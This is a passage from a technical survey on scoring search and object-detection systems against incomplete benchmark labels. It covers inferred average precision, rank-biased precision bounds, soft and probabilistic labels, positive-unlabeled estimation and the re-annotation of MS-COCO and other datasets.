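Both methods need items that someone has judged invalid, so they fail on benchmarks that record only positives, such as MS-COCO's original labels or PROBE's list of fixed bugs. After the evaluator deletes everything unrecorded, only valid items remain, and any system that returns at least one recorded answer has a precision of 100%. In bpref, *n*<sub>r</sub> is always zero, so the score is the share of recorded answers that the system returns at any rank, and a search system that ranks the whole collection would always score 1.

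### Estimating from a random sample

Builders who can't afford to judge a whole pool can have assessors judge a random sample of it. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, show how to estimate average precision from such a sample. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where valid items appear, with zero for each valid item that the system does not return. It is also the expected result of a simple random procedure:

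1. Pick a valid item at random and note its rank, *k*.
2. Pick a rank at random between 1 and *k*.
3. Write down 1 if the item there is valid and 0 if it is not.

The second and third steps give the precision at rank *k* on average. *Inferred average precision* estimates that precision for each valid item in the sample and then takes the mean:

estimated precision at *k* = (1 + *D* × *v* / (*v* + *u*)) / *k*

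The 1 stands for the valid item at rank *k*. *D* is the number of items above it that were in the pool. Assessors judged *v* of these valid and *u* invalid. Yilmaz and Aslam add a small constant to *v* and *u* so that the formula still works when both are zero. Suppose a valid item is in tenth place, seven of the nine items above it were in the pool, and assessors judged three of the seven and found one valid. The estimate is (1 + 7 × 1/3) / 10, or 33%, with the two items from outside the pool counted as invalid.

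Yilmaz and Aslam repeated the label-removal experiment on the TREC-8 collection. The errors below are root-mean-square differences from average precision with all labels:

| Labels kept | Error, inferred average precision | Error, bpref-10 | τ, inferred average precision | τ, bpref-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.920 | 0.899 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.843 | 0.807 |

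Comparing the errors overstates the difference, because bpref was not designed to estimate average precision. The values of τ are a fairer comparison, and they differ only slightly.

The method requires a random sample from a known pool. Fröbe and colleagues point out that it does not really work for a system added later, because the documents that only this system returns had no defined chance of being sampled. The formula counts anything outside the pool as invalid, so it would penalise the new system for whatever it alone has found.

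### Reporting the lowest and highest possible score

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess which unjudged outputs are valid can report a range of possible scores. *Rank-biased precision*, a metric that Moffat and Zobel introduced in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008), makes this range easy to calculate. It assumes a user who reads down the list, continuing from each result to the next with a fixed probability *p*, called the *persistence*. The result at rank *r* has the weight (1 − *p*) × *p*<sup>r−1</sup>, and the weights of an endless list add up to 1. The lowest possible score is the total weight of the items judged valid, and the highest is 1 minus the total weight of the items judged invalid. The difference between these scores is called the *residual*.

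For the five results above and a persistence of 0.8, the weights are:

| Rank | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid | 0.200 |
| 2 | Unjudged | 0.160 |
| 3 | Invalid | 0.128 |
| 4 | Unjudged | 0.102 |
| 5 | Unjudged | 0.082 |
| 6 and below | Not seen | 0.328 |

The score lies between 0.20 and 1 − 0.128, or about 0.87. Almost half of the residual of 0.67 comes from results ranked below fifth, so judging the three unjudged items would only about halve it. Lowering the persistence to *p* = 0.5 gives the results below fifth less weight and narrows the range to 0.50 to 0.875, but the score then describes a much less patient user.

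Ranges are far narrower on a well-judged collection. In *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025) give an example from a 2019 TREC passage collection in which one system averaged 0.630 over 43 queries, with a residual of only 0.016. They repeat Moffat and Zobel's advice to use the lower bound as the score and print the residual beside it.

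The bounds show which of two systems is better when the lowest possible score of one is above the highest possible score of the other. At a persistence of 0.8, a system whose first five results are all valid scores at least 0.67. A system whose first two results are invalid scores at most 0.64, even if everything below them is valid, so it must be worse. The list in the table could score as much as 0.87, so it might be better or worse than the first system.

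Two systems can sometimes be ranked even when their possible score ranges overlap, because they may share unjudged items. Suppose the top five results of systems A and B contain the same two unjudged items. Of the other three results, two are valid for A and one is valid for B. A's precision is between 40% and 80%, and B's is between 20% and 60%. But any verdict on the shared items changes both scores equally, so A leads by 20 percentage points in every case. An evaluator should therefore calculate bounds on the difference between two systems' scores as well as on each score.

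These bounds account only for missing judgements. A lead that is certain on the test queries can still be due to the choice of queries, which a significance test can assess. If a benchmark records only positives, no output is known to be wrong, so every system's upper bound is 1 and the ranges always overlap.

The same approach can fail for metrics that compare a system with a perfect ranking, such as nDCG. In an example from Fröbe and colleagues, a system returns a slightly relevant document (grade 1) followed by an unjudged one. Counting the unjudged document as irrelevant gives the list a perfect score of 1.00, which should be the lower bound. But if that document is more relevant than the first (grade 2), a perfect system would have put it first, and the true score is 0.80. Such violations were rare and small in their experiments. Some bounds always hold, but they are often too wide to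 be useful.

### Old labels and neural search systems

Neural search systems are a good test of these methods, because many of them appeared after the labels they are scored on. Fröbe and colleagues used TREC-COVID, a collection of 171,332 documents about the coronavirus, and three neural models that had not contributed to its pool. Other researchers had later judged the missing documents, so the scores with full judgements are known. The table shows nDCG@10:

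| System | Unjudged in top ten | Unjudged counted as wrong | Condensed list | Score after judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.555 |
| Best system in TREC-COVID's first round | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Either shortcut can reverse the ranking of two systems. Counting unjudged documents as wrong puts ANCE below the best first-round system, although ANCE is better. Using condensed lists puts TAS-B above that same system, although TAS-B is much worse. Simple bounds would not have settled either comparison, since they range from 0.652 to 0.853 for ANCE and from 0.481 to 0.871 for TAS-B.

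Condensed lists scored all three models too high because judged documents are not a random sample. Assessors judged them because other systems had also ranked them highly, which makes them more likely to be relevant. In TREC-COVID, 37% of the pooled documents were relevant, compared with 25% of the previously unjudged ones.

As a compromise, Fröbe and colleagues give each unjudged document a random label, with probabilities based on the labels in the pool and among the system's other results. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the most likely score. For ANCE and ColBERT, the method's estimates were within 0.012 of the scores calculated after the documents had been judged. They describe the method as the most accurate in all cases, but its estimate for TAS-B was 0.078 too high, a slightly larger error than counting unjudged documents as wrong, which gave a score 0.074 too low.

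They also ran leave-out tests on three other collections, removing one research group at a time. The table compares the resulting system rankings with the ranking on all labels:

| Collection | Relevant share of the unjudged documents | τ, counted as wrong | τ, condensed lists | τ, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 4% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| ClueWeb09 | 20% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
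| ClueWeb12 | 33% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Counting unjudged documents as wrong worked well when few of them were relevant and poorly when a third were. Three collections are too few to show at what share the method becomes unreliable, but an evaluator can estimate the relevant share for a new system by judging a small sample of its unjudged results.

Old TREC collections can still evaluate neural systems if assessors judged them thoroughly enough. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* had assessors judge 3,842 previously unjudged documents from TREC-8, a 1999 collection. These documents were returned by three neural systems, two word-matching systems and 52 old submissions that had not been in the pool. Only 158 of them (4%) were relevant, and the system rankings with and without the new judgments had a τ above 0.99.

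This result is convincing for TREC-8 but hard to extend to other collections. TREC-8 has about 1,700 judgements per query, and skilled human searchers contributed to its pool. The neural systems were also weak on it because they had no training on this kind of text, and two of the three scored below the word-matching method BM25. The paper argues that even a stronger system would be unlikely to receive an unfair score, because that would require finding many new relevant documents and ranking them above most of the known ones.

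That is what seems to have happened with Rank1, the re-ranker that had many unjudged passages in the tests by Meng and colleagues. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, compared the model they had developed with older re-rankers on a TREC passage collection from 2019, and then labelled the unjudged passages themselves:

| Re-ranker | nDCG@10, original labels | nDCG@10, new labels | Share of top ten originally judged |
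|---|---|---|---|
| RankLLaMA 13B | 77.2 | 76.9 | 96.1% |
| RankLLaMA 7B | 76.2 | 76.9 | 96.1% |
| MonoT5 3B | 72.0 | 74.8 | 91.2% |
| Rank1-7B | 66.1 | 78.6 | 83.5% |
| Rank1-32B | 66.0 | 80.1 | 81.9% |
| Rank1-14B | 64.8 | 77.6 | 82.3% |

All three Rank1 models moved from the bottom of the table to the top. The size of the change is less certain than its direction, because Rank1's developers did the judging. They also re-examined passages that TREC's assessors had marked as wrong, so part of the gain may come from changed verdicts. Still, they found 87% of Rank1-14B's previously unjudged passages relevant, and a somewhat stricter judge would also have accepted many of them.

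Larger collections make the problem worse. *Too Many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) reports that TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track used a much larger collection, and most queries had so many relevant documents that the judging budget ran out before assessors had found an adequate sample.

*Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers chose queries for which the labels could be nearly complete. Assessors judged up to 100 passages per query and dropped the query if at least half were relevant or none was. Software trained on these judgements then proposed more passages, usually 25 at a time. The organisers accepted a query once assessors had judged at least 150 passages, of which more than three but less than 40% were relevant. Of 229 candidate queries, 76 entered the test set. Counting unjudged passages as wrong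 is safer on these queries, but the procedure excludes queries with very many valid answers, so the scores may not show how well systems handle such queries.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how the labels were made:

| Labels available | Method |
|---|---|
| Valid and invalid items from a deep pool of varied systems | Count unjudged items as wrong |
| A random sample of a known pool to which all the tested systems contributed | Inferred average precision |
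| Valid and invalid items, judged for reasons unrelated to validity | Condensed lists |
| Valid and invalid items from a shallow pool, with new systems to test | Rank-biased precision with its residual |
| Valid items only | Recall@k if the recorded answers are a random sample of the valid ones; otherwise, judge a sample of the outputs |

Whatever the scoring method, the evaluator should report the share of unjudged items in each system's top results. If that share is much larger for one system than for another, as it was for Rank1, a difference in their scores may reflect only the missing labels.

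When the bounds don't determine which of two systems scores higher, a few extra judgements may settle it. In rank-biased precision, an item's weight depends on its rank, so an unjudged item can change the gap between the two scores by at most the difference between its weights in the two rankings. At a persistence of 0.8, an item that one system ranks first and the other does not return can change the gap by 0.2, while an item that both rank second cannot change it. Assessors should therefore start with the items whose weights differ most.

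## Replacing yes-or-no labels with probabilities

An evaluator can give an unjudged result partial credit instead of counting it as right or wrong. A *soft label* replaces a yes-or-no label with a number between 0 and 1. It can distinguish a photograph that almost certainly fits a caption from an unrelated one, even if the benchmark records neither as a match. But researchers use the term for three different quantities, and a score that makes sense for one can be meaningless for another.

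### Three quantities called soft labels

| Quantity | What a value of 0.5 means | Do the values for one input add up to 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Validity probability | The item has a 50% chance of being valid | Not in general |
| Acceptance share | Half of the annotators accept the item | Only if each annotator must pick exactly one option |
| Credit share | The item is one of two valid options that divide one unit of credit | Yes |

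A validity probability expresses the evaluator's uncertainty about whether an answer is valid, and a careful check will usually turn it into 0 or 1. An acceptance share is the fraction of a group of people who accept the answer. Asking more people makes the estimate more precise, but the share may well stay near one half. A credit share depends on how many other options are valid, so a valid answer can have a low share.

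MMDM, a benchmark by Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026), uses credit shares. It tests models that assign probabilities to a list of options in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. In 633 of its 5,448 questions, several options are equally valid, for example when any of four software tools could fulfil a request. The benchmark gives each valid option a reference value of 1 divided by the number of valid options, so each of the four tools gets 0.25.

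If an evaluator used these values as credit per item, each valid answer would receive less credit on questions with more valid answers. A system that picked one of the four good tools would score 0.25, but it would score 1 for picking the only good tool on another question. A system that returned all four good tools and nothing else would have a precision of (4 × 0.25) / 4 = 25%, even though every result is right.

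MMDM avoids this problem by scoring how a model ranks the options. A response is correct if it gives every valid option a higher probability than every invalid one. The best of 28 models passed this strict test on only 36.8% of these questions. The best result on questions with one valid option was 76.0%.

A second MMDM score also rewards models for dividing probability evenly among the valid options. Suppose a model gives two valid tools 0.8 and 0.1 and no other tool more than 0.05. Both valid tools rank above all the others, but this score is only 0.31 out of 1. The uneven split wouldn't matter to someone who needs just one working tool.

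Another 703 MMDM questions use the same number format to express real uncertainty. If a service works 70% of the time, the reference label is 0.7 for "success" and 0.3 for "failure". A value of 0.5 can mean that a tool is fully valid in one question and that an outcome has an even chance in another, so benchmark designers have to state which meaning their soft labels have.

### From the chance of being recorded to the chance of being valid

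A program can learn from existing labels to estimate the probability that the benchmark records an item. This differs from the probability that the item is valid, as *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) showed how to convert the first probability into the second.

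If there are 100 items that the program cannot distinguish, and each has a 10% chance of being on record, about 10 are on record. If the benchmark's coverage is 20%, those 10 are a fifth of the valid items, so about 50 of the 100 are valid. About 40 of the 90 unrecorded items, or 44%, are therefore valid.

In general, let *g* be the probability that an item is on record, given what it looks like, and let *c* be the coverage. The derivation needs two assumptions: every recorded item is valid, and every valid item has the same chance *c* of being recorded. An item is on record only if it is valid and the annotators recorded it, so

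*g* = P(valid) × *c*, and therefore P(valid) = *g* / *c*

For an unrecorded item, Bayes' rule gives

P(valid, given unrecorded) = P(unrecorded, given valid) × P(valid) / P(unrecorded)

= (1 − *c*) × (*g* / *c*) / (1 − *g*)

= ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (*g* / (1 − *g*))

With *c* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.1, the two results are 0.50 and 0.44, as in the count above. The sum of the second probability over all unrecorded items estimates how many valid answers the benchmark is missing.

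The value of *c* does not affect the ranking of items, because *g* / *c* rises whenever *g* does, but it strongly affects the probabilities. If the true coverage is 0.2 and the evaluator uses 0.15, the unrecorded item's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.63.

Elkan and Noto prefer to estimate *c* by averaging *g* over recorded items that the program did not see in training. They reason that a recorded item is certainly valid, so its *g* should equal *c*. In a simulation with a true coverage of 0.2, this gave an estimate of 0.193 from only 20 recorded items.

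But this argument works only if valid items look different from invalid ones. The program computes *g* from an item's appearance, so in the example with 100 similar items, the recorded ones also have a *g* of 0.1. If every valid item were like these, the estimate of *c* would be 0.1, half the true value, and the conversion would treat all 100 items as valid. Using the highest *g* in the data to estimate *c* instead requires only that some items be unmistakably valid, but this estimate is unstable because it depends on a single item.

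A human audit is a safer way to estimate coverage. Bekker and Davis (2018) show in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that coverage equals the share of items on record divided by the share that are valid. If the benchmark records 2% of the items and people accept 10% of a random sample, coverage is 20%. In document search, though, valid items may be so rare that a random sample contains almost none.

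### When valid items are not recorded at random

The assumption that every valid item has the same chance of being recorded often fails. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that recorded items can be easier to obtain or more obviously valid than the rest.

If annotators are more likely to record some valid items than others, each item needs its own value in place of *c*. Suppose an obscure document has *g* = 0.04, and annotators record only 5% of valid documents like it. Its probability of being valid is 0.04 / 0.05 = 80%, but using the overall coverage of 20% gives 0.04 / 0.2 = 20%. This error underrates systems that find obscure answers, just as yes-or-no labels do.

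In one common kind of bias, valid items are less likely to be recorded the more they resemble invalid ones. Bekker and Davis show that *g* still ranks items correctly in this case, although *g* / *c* gives the wrong probabilities. To correct the probabilities, an evaluator has to know how the recording worked or make further assumptions. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either need each item's recording probability or assume too much about these probabilities.

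Benchmarks with one recorded answer per input break the assumption even if annotators pick that answer at random. Suppose half of the queries have 2 valid passages and half have 20, and the benchmark records one for each. Overall coverage is 2/22, or 9.1%. Now take a passage that has an 80% chance of being valid, and a program that can tell the two kinds of query apart:

| | Query with 2 valid passages | Query with 20 valid passages |
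|---|---|---|
| Coverage for this query | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that the passage is on record (*g*) | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| *g* divided by the query's own coverage | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *g* divided by overall coverage | 4.4 | 0.44 |

A result of 4.4 is clearly wrong because a probability cannot exceed 1, but 0.44 looks plausible even though it is far too low. Using each query's own coverage would solve the problem, but that requires knowing how many valid passages each query has, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. The D-MERIT experiments showed that average recall stays correct if passages are recorded at random within each query, but this conversion also needs equal coverage across queries.

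### Precision and recall with probabilities

Once each item has a validity probability *w*, an evaluator can add up probabilities instead of counting recorded answers:

weighted precision = sum of *w* over the returned items / number of returned items

weighted recall = sum of *w* over the returned items / sum of *w* over all items

Suppose a system returns four results:

| Result | Status | *w* |
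|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recorded as valid | 1.0 |
| 2 | Unrecorded, probably valid | 0.8 |
| 3 | Unrecorded, doubtful | 0.4 |
| 4 | Judged invalid | 0.0 |

Counting only the recorded answer gives a precision of 1/4 = 0.25. Weighted precision is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.0) / 4 = 0.55, which is the expected precision if the probabilities are right. The list's true precision could still be different. If the two uncertain results are independent, there is a 12% chance that it is 0.25, a 56% chance that it is 0.50 and a 32% chance that it is 0.75. Averaging over thousands of lists removes most of this uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the bias from probabilities that are systematically too high or too low.

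For recall, suppose the collection contains two more plausible items, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which the system did not return. Measured recall is 100%, because the system found the only recorded answer, while weighted recall is 2.2 / 3.3 = 67%. Weighted recall only approximates the expected recall, which is 69% here, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

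Small errors in the probabilities distort weighted recall much more than weighted precision, because recall's denominator sums the probabilities of every item in the collection. If a program gave each of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages a probability of one in 100,000 instead of zero, the denominator for every query would grow by 88, as if there were 88 more valid passages. Recall would then be close to zero for any system that returns a short list. Evaluators can limit the sum to a pool of plausible candidates, but the result only measures recall within that pool.

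A simpler approach is to convert soft labels back into yes-or-no labels with a threshold, usually 0.5. This discards information and can distort the number of items counted as valid. If ten items each have a probability of 0.4, about four should be valid, but a threshold of 0.5 counts none of them, and if each has a probability of 0.6, it counts all ten when about six should be valid. Plausible Match, the automatic extension of MS-COCO, in effect gave full weight to a set of photographs of which only 57% fitted the caption.

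### Fuzzy precision and recall

Weighted precision treats a system's output as a plain list. Many systems also give each item a score between 0 and 1. Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, compare that score, *q*, with the soft label, *w*, and count the smaller of the two as the amount they have in common:

fuzzy precision = sum of min(*q*, *w*) / sum of *q*

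fuzzy recall = sum of min(*q*, *w*) / sum of *w*

If the system gives the four results above scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the amounts in common are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Fuzzy precision is 2.1 / 2.5 = 84%, and fuzzy recall over these four items is 2.1 / 2.2 = 95%. If the system gives every returned item a score of 1, min(*q*, *w*) is *w*, and fuzzy precision equals weighted precision. If the labels are also 0 or 1, both formulas reduce to the ordinary ones.

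Harju and Mesaros developed the method for a 2023 competition in detecting sounds in recordings, such as those made on streets. Up to 50 crowd workers heard each second of audio, and the soft label for a sound was the share of workers who reported it, weighted by each worker's estimated competence. The organisers scored entries with a threshold of 0.5 and had to drop 6 of the 17 kinds of sound from the test because too few segments passed it, whereas fuzzy scores can include all 17.

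The thresholded scores were also a poorer measure of how close a system came to the labels. In one constructed example, every system score and its label were close to 0.5 but on opposite sides of it. The thresholded F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was zero, while the fuzzy F1 was 84%. Thresholding mattered less with real systems. Three trained systems ranked in the same order on thresholded and fuzzy macro F1, which averages F1 over kinds of sound, although two of them had thresholded scores too close to tell apart. Harju and Mesaros say that thresholding is unlikely to mislead much when results are averaged over many segments.

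Fuzzy scores suit acceptance shares better than validity probabilities. If 40% of listeners hear a car, a system that outputs 0.4 has predicted their answers correctly and deserves full marks. But suppose a valid document is labeled 0.44 only because nobody has checked it. A system that correctly gives it a score of 1 gets a fuzzy precision of 44% on that item, while a system that matches the evaluator's uncertainty by outputting 0.44 gets 100%.

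### Which soft metrics agree with people

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compares six metrics and 14 training methods on six text datasets on which annotators disagreed. The tasks include identifying hate speech and moral sentiment, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper's soft labels give the share of annotators who accepted each possible label.

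When each text belongs to exactly one class, their main metric is *soft accuracy*, the overlap between the predicted and actual shares, averaged over texts. If annotators split 50–50 and a model predicts 20–80, soft accuracy is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. When a text can belong to several classes, they use *soft micro F1*, the fuzzy F1 score calculated over all texts and classes together.

The established alternative is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. This alternative gives the prediction 0.93 on the same 50–50 split. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that this score is never lower than soft accuracy, and they argue that values so close to 1 can make a poor prediction look good.

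The test of which metric agrees with expert opinion used descriptions of legal problems that practising lawyers had assigned to 33 areas of law. Eighteen lawyers made about 1,200 pairwise comparisons between the outputs of differently trained models. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the lawyers' preferences across the training methods. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

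| Metric | Correlation, RoBERTa (small model) | Correlation, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary micro F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of entropies (how divided opinion is) | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that soft micro F1 and the Jensen–Shannon score are the best of the six. The table only partly supports this. For RoBERTa, the Jensen–Shannon score did worse than both ordinary F1 scores, and soft micro F1 did only slightly better than its ordinary version. For Llama 3, the soft metrics did better, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Each correlation covers at most 13 training methods on one dataset, so ease of interpretation is the stronger reason to prefer soft micro F1.

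The results for training were clearer. Two simple methods did best. One treats every annotator's answer as a separate training example, and the other trains the model to predict the acceptance shares. Both beat training on the majority answer in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. They also matched or beat models trained directly on the metric under test in 23 of 26 cases. The lawyers' preferences agreed less well with this ranking. With Llama 3, the lawyers ranked the majority-answer method fourth of 13 and the separate-examples method eighth.

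### Re-annotating four object-detection benchmarks

In the legal data, annotators could consider every option. In a photograph, they first have to notice the object. Penquitt and colleagues combined a search for missing objects with soft labels when they re-annotated all or part of four benchmarks: MS-COCO, Pascal VOC (everyday scenes), KITTI and Cityscapes (both street scenes). They divided the work into small tasks:

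1. Three annotators in turn looked for one class of object in each photograph, such as cars, and marked every example with a point. Each saw the earlier points and added what was missing. The instructions told them to mark doubtful objects too.
2. Two annotators in turn drew or corrected a box around each marked object.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". The class from the first step appeared as the suggested answer. The soft label is the share of votes for each class.
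4. Some boxes received 11 or more extra votes, including those that an annotator could not classify. Experts merged duplicate boxes, and software corrected for annotators' tendency to accept the suggested class.

The project paid about €22,500 for 5,000 hours of annotation, at €4.50 an hour. Eleven votes on an object took 17 to 21 seconds in total, so soft labels are affordable when the question is this simple. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators only added objects to the original labels.

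The table counts an object in the new labels if one class received more than half of the votes. Three experts examined 600 photographs from each benchmark, except Cityscapes, where they examined all 500 validation photographs, to measure how many objects were still missing.

| Benchmark | Objects, original labels | Objects, new labels | Change | Missed by original labels | Missed by new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
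| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| MS-COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |

Most of the additions are small or crowded objects. In MS-COCO, the number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and labelled books from 1,161 to 3,218. In KITTI, about 70% of the missing boxes lie in "don't care" regions, which the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled. KITTI's labels therefore cover the objects the benchmark was meant to test much more completely than they cover all visible objects.

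The MS-COCO figures are inconsistent. If the original labels missed 13.1% of objects and the new ones miss 6.1%, the number of labeled objects should have risen by about 8%, but it rose by 40%. The experts counted 7.8 objects per photograph in their sample, whereas the new labels average 10.3. For the other three benchmarks, the experts counted more objects than the new labels contain, as expected. Perhaps the MS-COCO sample happened to contain few crowded scenes, or perhaps the experts did not count every carrot in a pile. The original labels cover about 71% of objects measured against the new labels and 87% measured against the experts' count.

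The new annotation also missed objects that the old one had found. In MS-COCO, 3,057 original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels, and a manual review accepted two-thirds of them. Adding the accepted boxes that also won a majority in a further vote reduced the share of missed objects from 6.1% to 3.6%. Builders who re-annotate a benchmark should check the old labels and merge the valid ones with the new.

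### Correcting for suggested answers

To measure how readily annotators confirm a suggested class, Penquitt and colleagues had 11 of them classify random samples of objects without a suggestion, with the classes mixed so that nobody could fall into a rhythm. This took about twice as long per answer. The table compares the average share of votes for the suggested class:

| Objects | With suggestion | Without suggestion | After correction |
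|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, kitchen items | 90.2% | 73.4% | 80.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 91.5% | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 88.8% | 82.7% | 88.2% |
| KITTI | 86.8% | 88.6% | 87.1% |

The bias was large for kitchen items, where a cup can look like a bowl, and absent in KITTI. Applying the same correction to every dataset would have made some labels worse.

One of the two correction methods uses the same formula as an audit whose judges accept every valid item and a share *δ* of the invalid ones. If a share *A* of the annotators accept the suggested class, and a share *δ* of those who don't see it accept it anyway, then the share who do see it is (*A* − *δ*) / (1 − *δ*). With *A* = 90% and *δ* = 40%, that is 83%.

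For kitchen items and Pascal VOC, a cruder method worked better. It multiplies the suggested class's share by a fixed factor and rescales all the shares to add up to 1. The factor for kitchen items is 0.3, so if the suggested class is "cup", nine votes for "cup" and two for "bowl" give "cup" a share of 57% instead of 82%. A unanimous vote stays at 100%, because no other class has any votes. This helps to explain why nearly half of the bias for kitchen items remained. The corrected figures may also slightly overstate how well the correction works, since they include the objects that Penquitt and colleagues used to choose it.

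### Average precision with soft labels

Evaluators usually calculate an object detector's average precision by sorting its boxes by confidence and taking the area under the curve of precision against recall. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled object enough and has the same class as that object.

Penquitt and colleagues' version, *average similarity*, scores how similar the detector's class probabilities are to the soft label instead of marking each detection right or wrong. Similarity is 1 minus the total variation distance, which under the standard definition is the amount the two distributions share. If 70% of annotators see a van and 30% a car, and the detector gives 90% to "van" and 10% to "car", the distributions share 0.7 on "van" and 0.1 on "car", so similarity is 0.8. The evaluator sorts the boxes by how concentrated their probabilities are and plots average similarity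 against recall. Boxes that match no labelled object count as "background", so a detector scores well on them by giving background a high probability.

The table shows results for MS-COCO. Average precision uses the new labels with at least 80% agreement. The last two columns show the average distance between the detector and the soft label; lower distances are better.

| Detector | Average precision | Average similarity | Distance, matched boxes | Distance, all boxes |
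|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 52.1 | 55.1 | 38.2 | 12.0 |
| YOLOv8-L | 47.8 | 46.6 | 33.1 | 17.6 |
| RT-DETR-L | 47.2 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 14.1 |
| YOLOv8-World | 43.8 | 48.1 | 37.6 | 16.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 43.1 | 44.0 | 24.7 | 18.2 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.6 | 35.8 | 75.2 | 13.9 |

Faster R-CNN comes closest to human opinion on the objects it finds, but it ranks fifth of six on average similarity. OWL-ViT is far from human opinion on matched boxes but close to the labels over all boxes, probably because most unmatched boxes have low confidence and so easily agree with the "background" label. As defined, the metric even seems to reward a detector for adding boxes to which it assigns almost no probability of containing an object. The distance on matched boxes better shows whether a detector's uncertainty matches people's, though it ignores missed objects.

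Average similarity also keeps the closed-world assumption. If a detector confidently finds a real object that is missing from the labels, the evaluator compares its answer with "background", so the similarity is close to zero.

### Items that nobody proposed

Soft labels help only with the items that receive them. If no annotator marked an object in the first step, the benchmark treats it as certainly absent, just as a document search benchmark treats a passage outside the pool as irrelevant.

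Software can propose some of the missing items. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods for finding errors in the original labels, most of which were missing objects. The most successful method listed the detector's boxes that matched no label, in order of confidence. At its best setting on MS-COCO, 38% of the boxes it proposed were real errors, and these made up 51% of all known errors. Three specialised methods did worse.

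The Elkan–Noto conversion assigns a probability to every item, including those that no person has seen. But a program trained on recorded answers will give a very low *g* to a valid answer that resembles none of them. The conversion turns this into a very low validity probability, so the answer still counts as almost certainly wrong.

### Checking the probabilities

Soft labels are *calibrated* if they match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the items labelled 0.8 are valid. Elkan and Noto note that logistic regression usually produces calibrated probabilities, but that many other methods, such as decision trees, do not. An evaluator can correct uncalibrated scores by fitting a curve that maps them to observed frequencies. Penquitt and colleagues did this for Grounding DINO's scores on MS-COCO and reduced the average calibration error from 3 percentage points to about 0.02. But they calibrated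 against the original labels, so the corrected scores estimate the probability that a detection matches a recorded object. Wherever the labels omit objects, this is lower than the probability that the detection is valid.

Calibration is also a different skill from choosing the right answer, so an evaluator should not assume that a model with accurate answers also gives good probabilities. In MMDM, more than half of the 28 models had a larger error on the probability questions than a dummy that gives every option the same probability. These included the model with the highest accuracy on questions with one valid option.

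Acceptance shares have a different weakness, which is that they are based on few votes. If 11 annotators are almost evenly split, the share in a larger group could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If three annotators vote two to one, and all shares were considered equally likely beforehand, there is a 31% chance that most people would agree with the outvoted annotator.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) build this uncertainty into the score. They studied photographs of skin conditions for which doctors had ranked possible diagnoses by likelihood. Some of the doctors' disagreement comes from mistakes, and the rest from photographs that do not contain enough information for a diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues draw many possible sets of class probabilities consistent with the doctors' answers and score the system against each, instead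 of using one fixed soft label.

The spread depends on how reliable the evaluator assumes the doctors to be, and that reliability is hard to estimate from the data. Stutz and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for a range of assumptions. Accuracy changed by several percentage points, enough to affect which model looked best. The usual method of taking the top diagnosis as the truth greatly overestimated performance. If two systems swap ranks within the plausible range of reliability, the labels can't show which is better.

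### When the labelling model resembles the system under test

Many evaluators will get validity probabilities from a language model or a search model, which creates a risk of circularity. Meng and colleagues found that re-rankers used as judges gave their highest scores to themselves and related models, and probabilities do not remove this bias. Suppose a labelling model gives a probability of 0.8 to each result from systems A and B. B's results are valid 80% of the time, but A's are valid only 50% of the time because A resembles the labelling model and makes the same mistakes. Both systems have a weighted precision of 80%, although B is much better.

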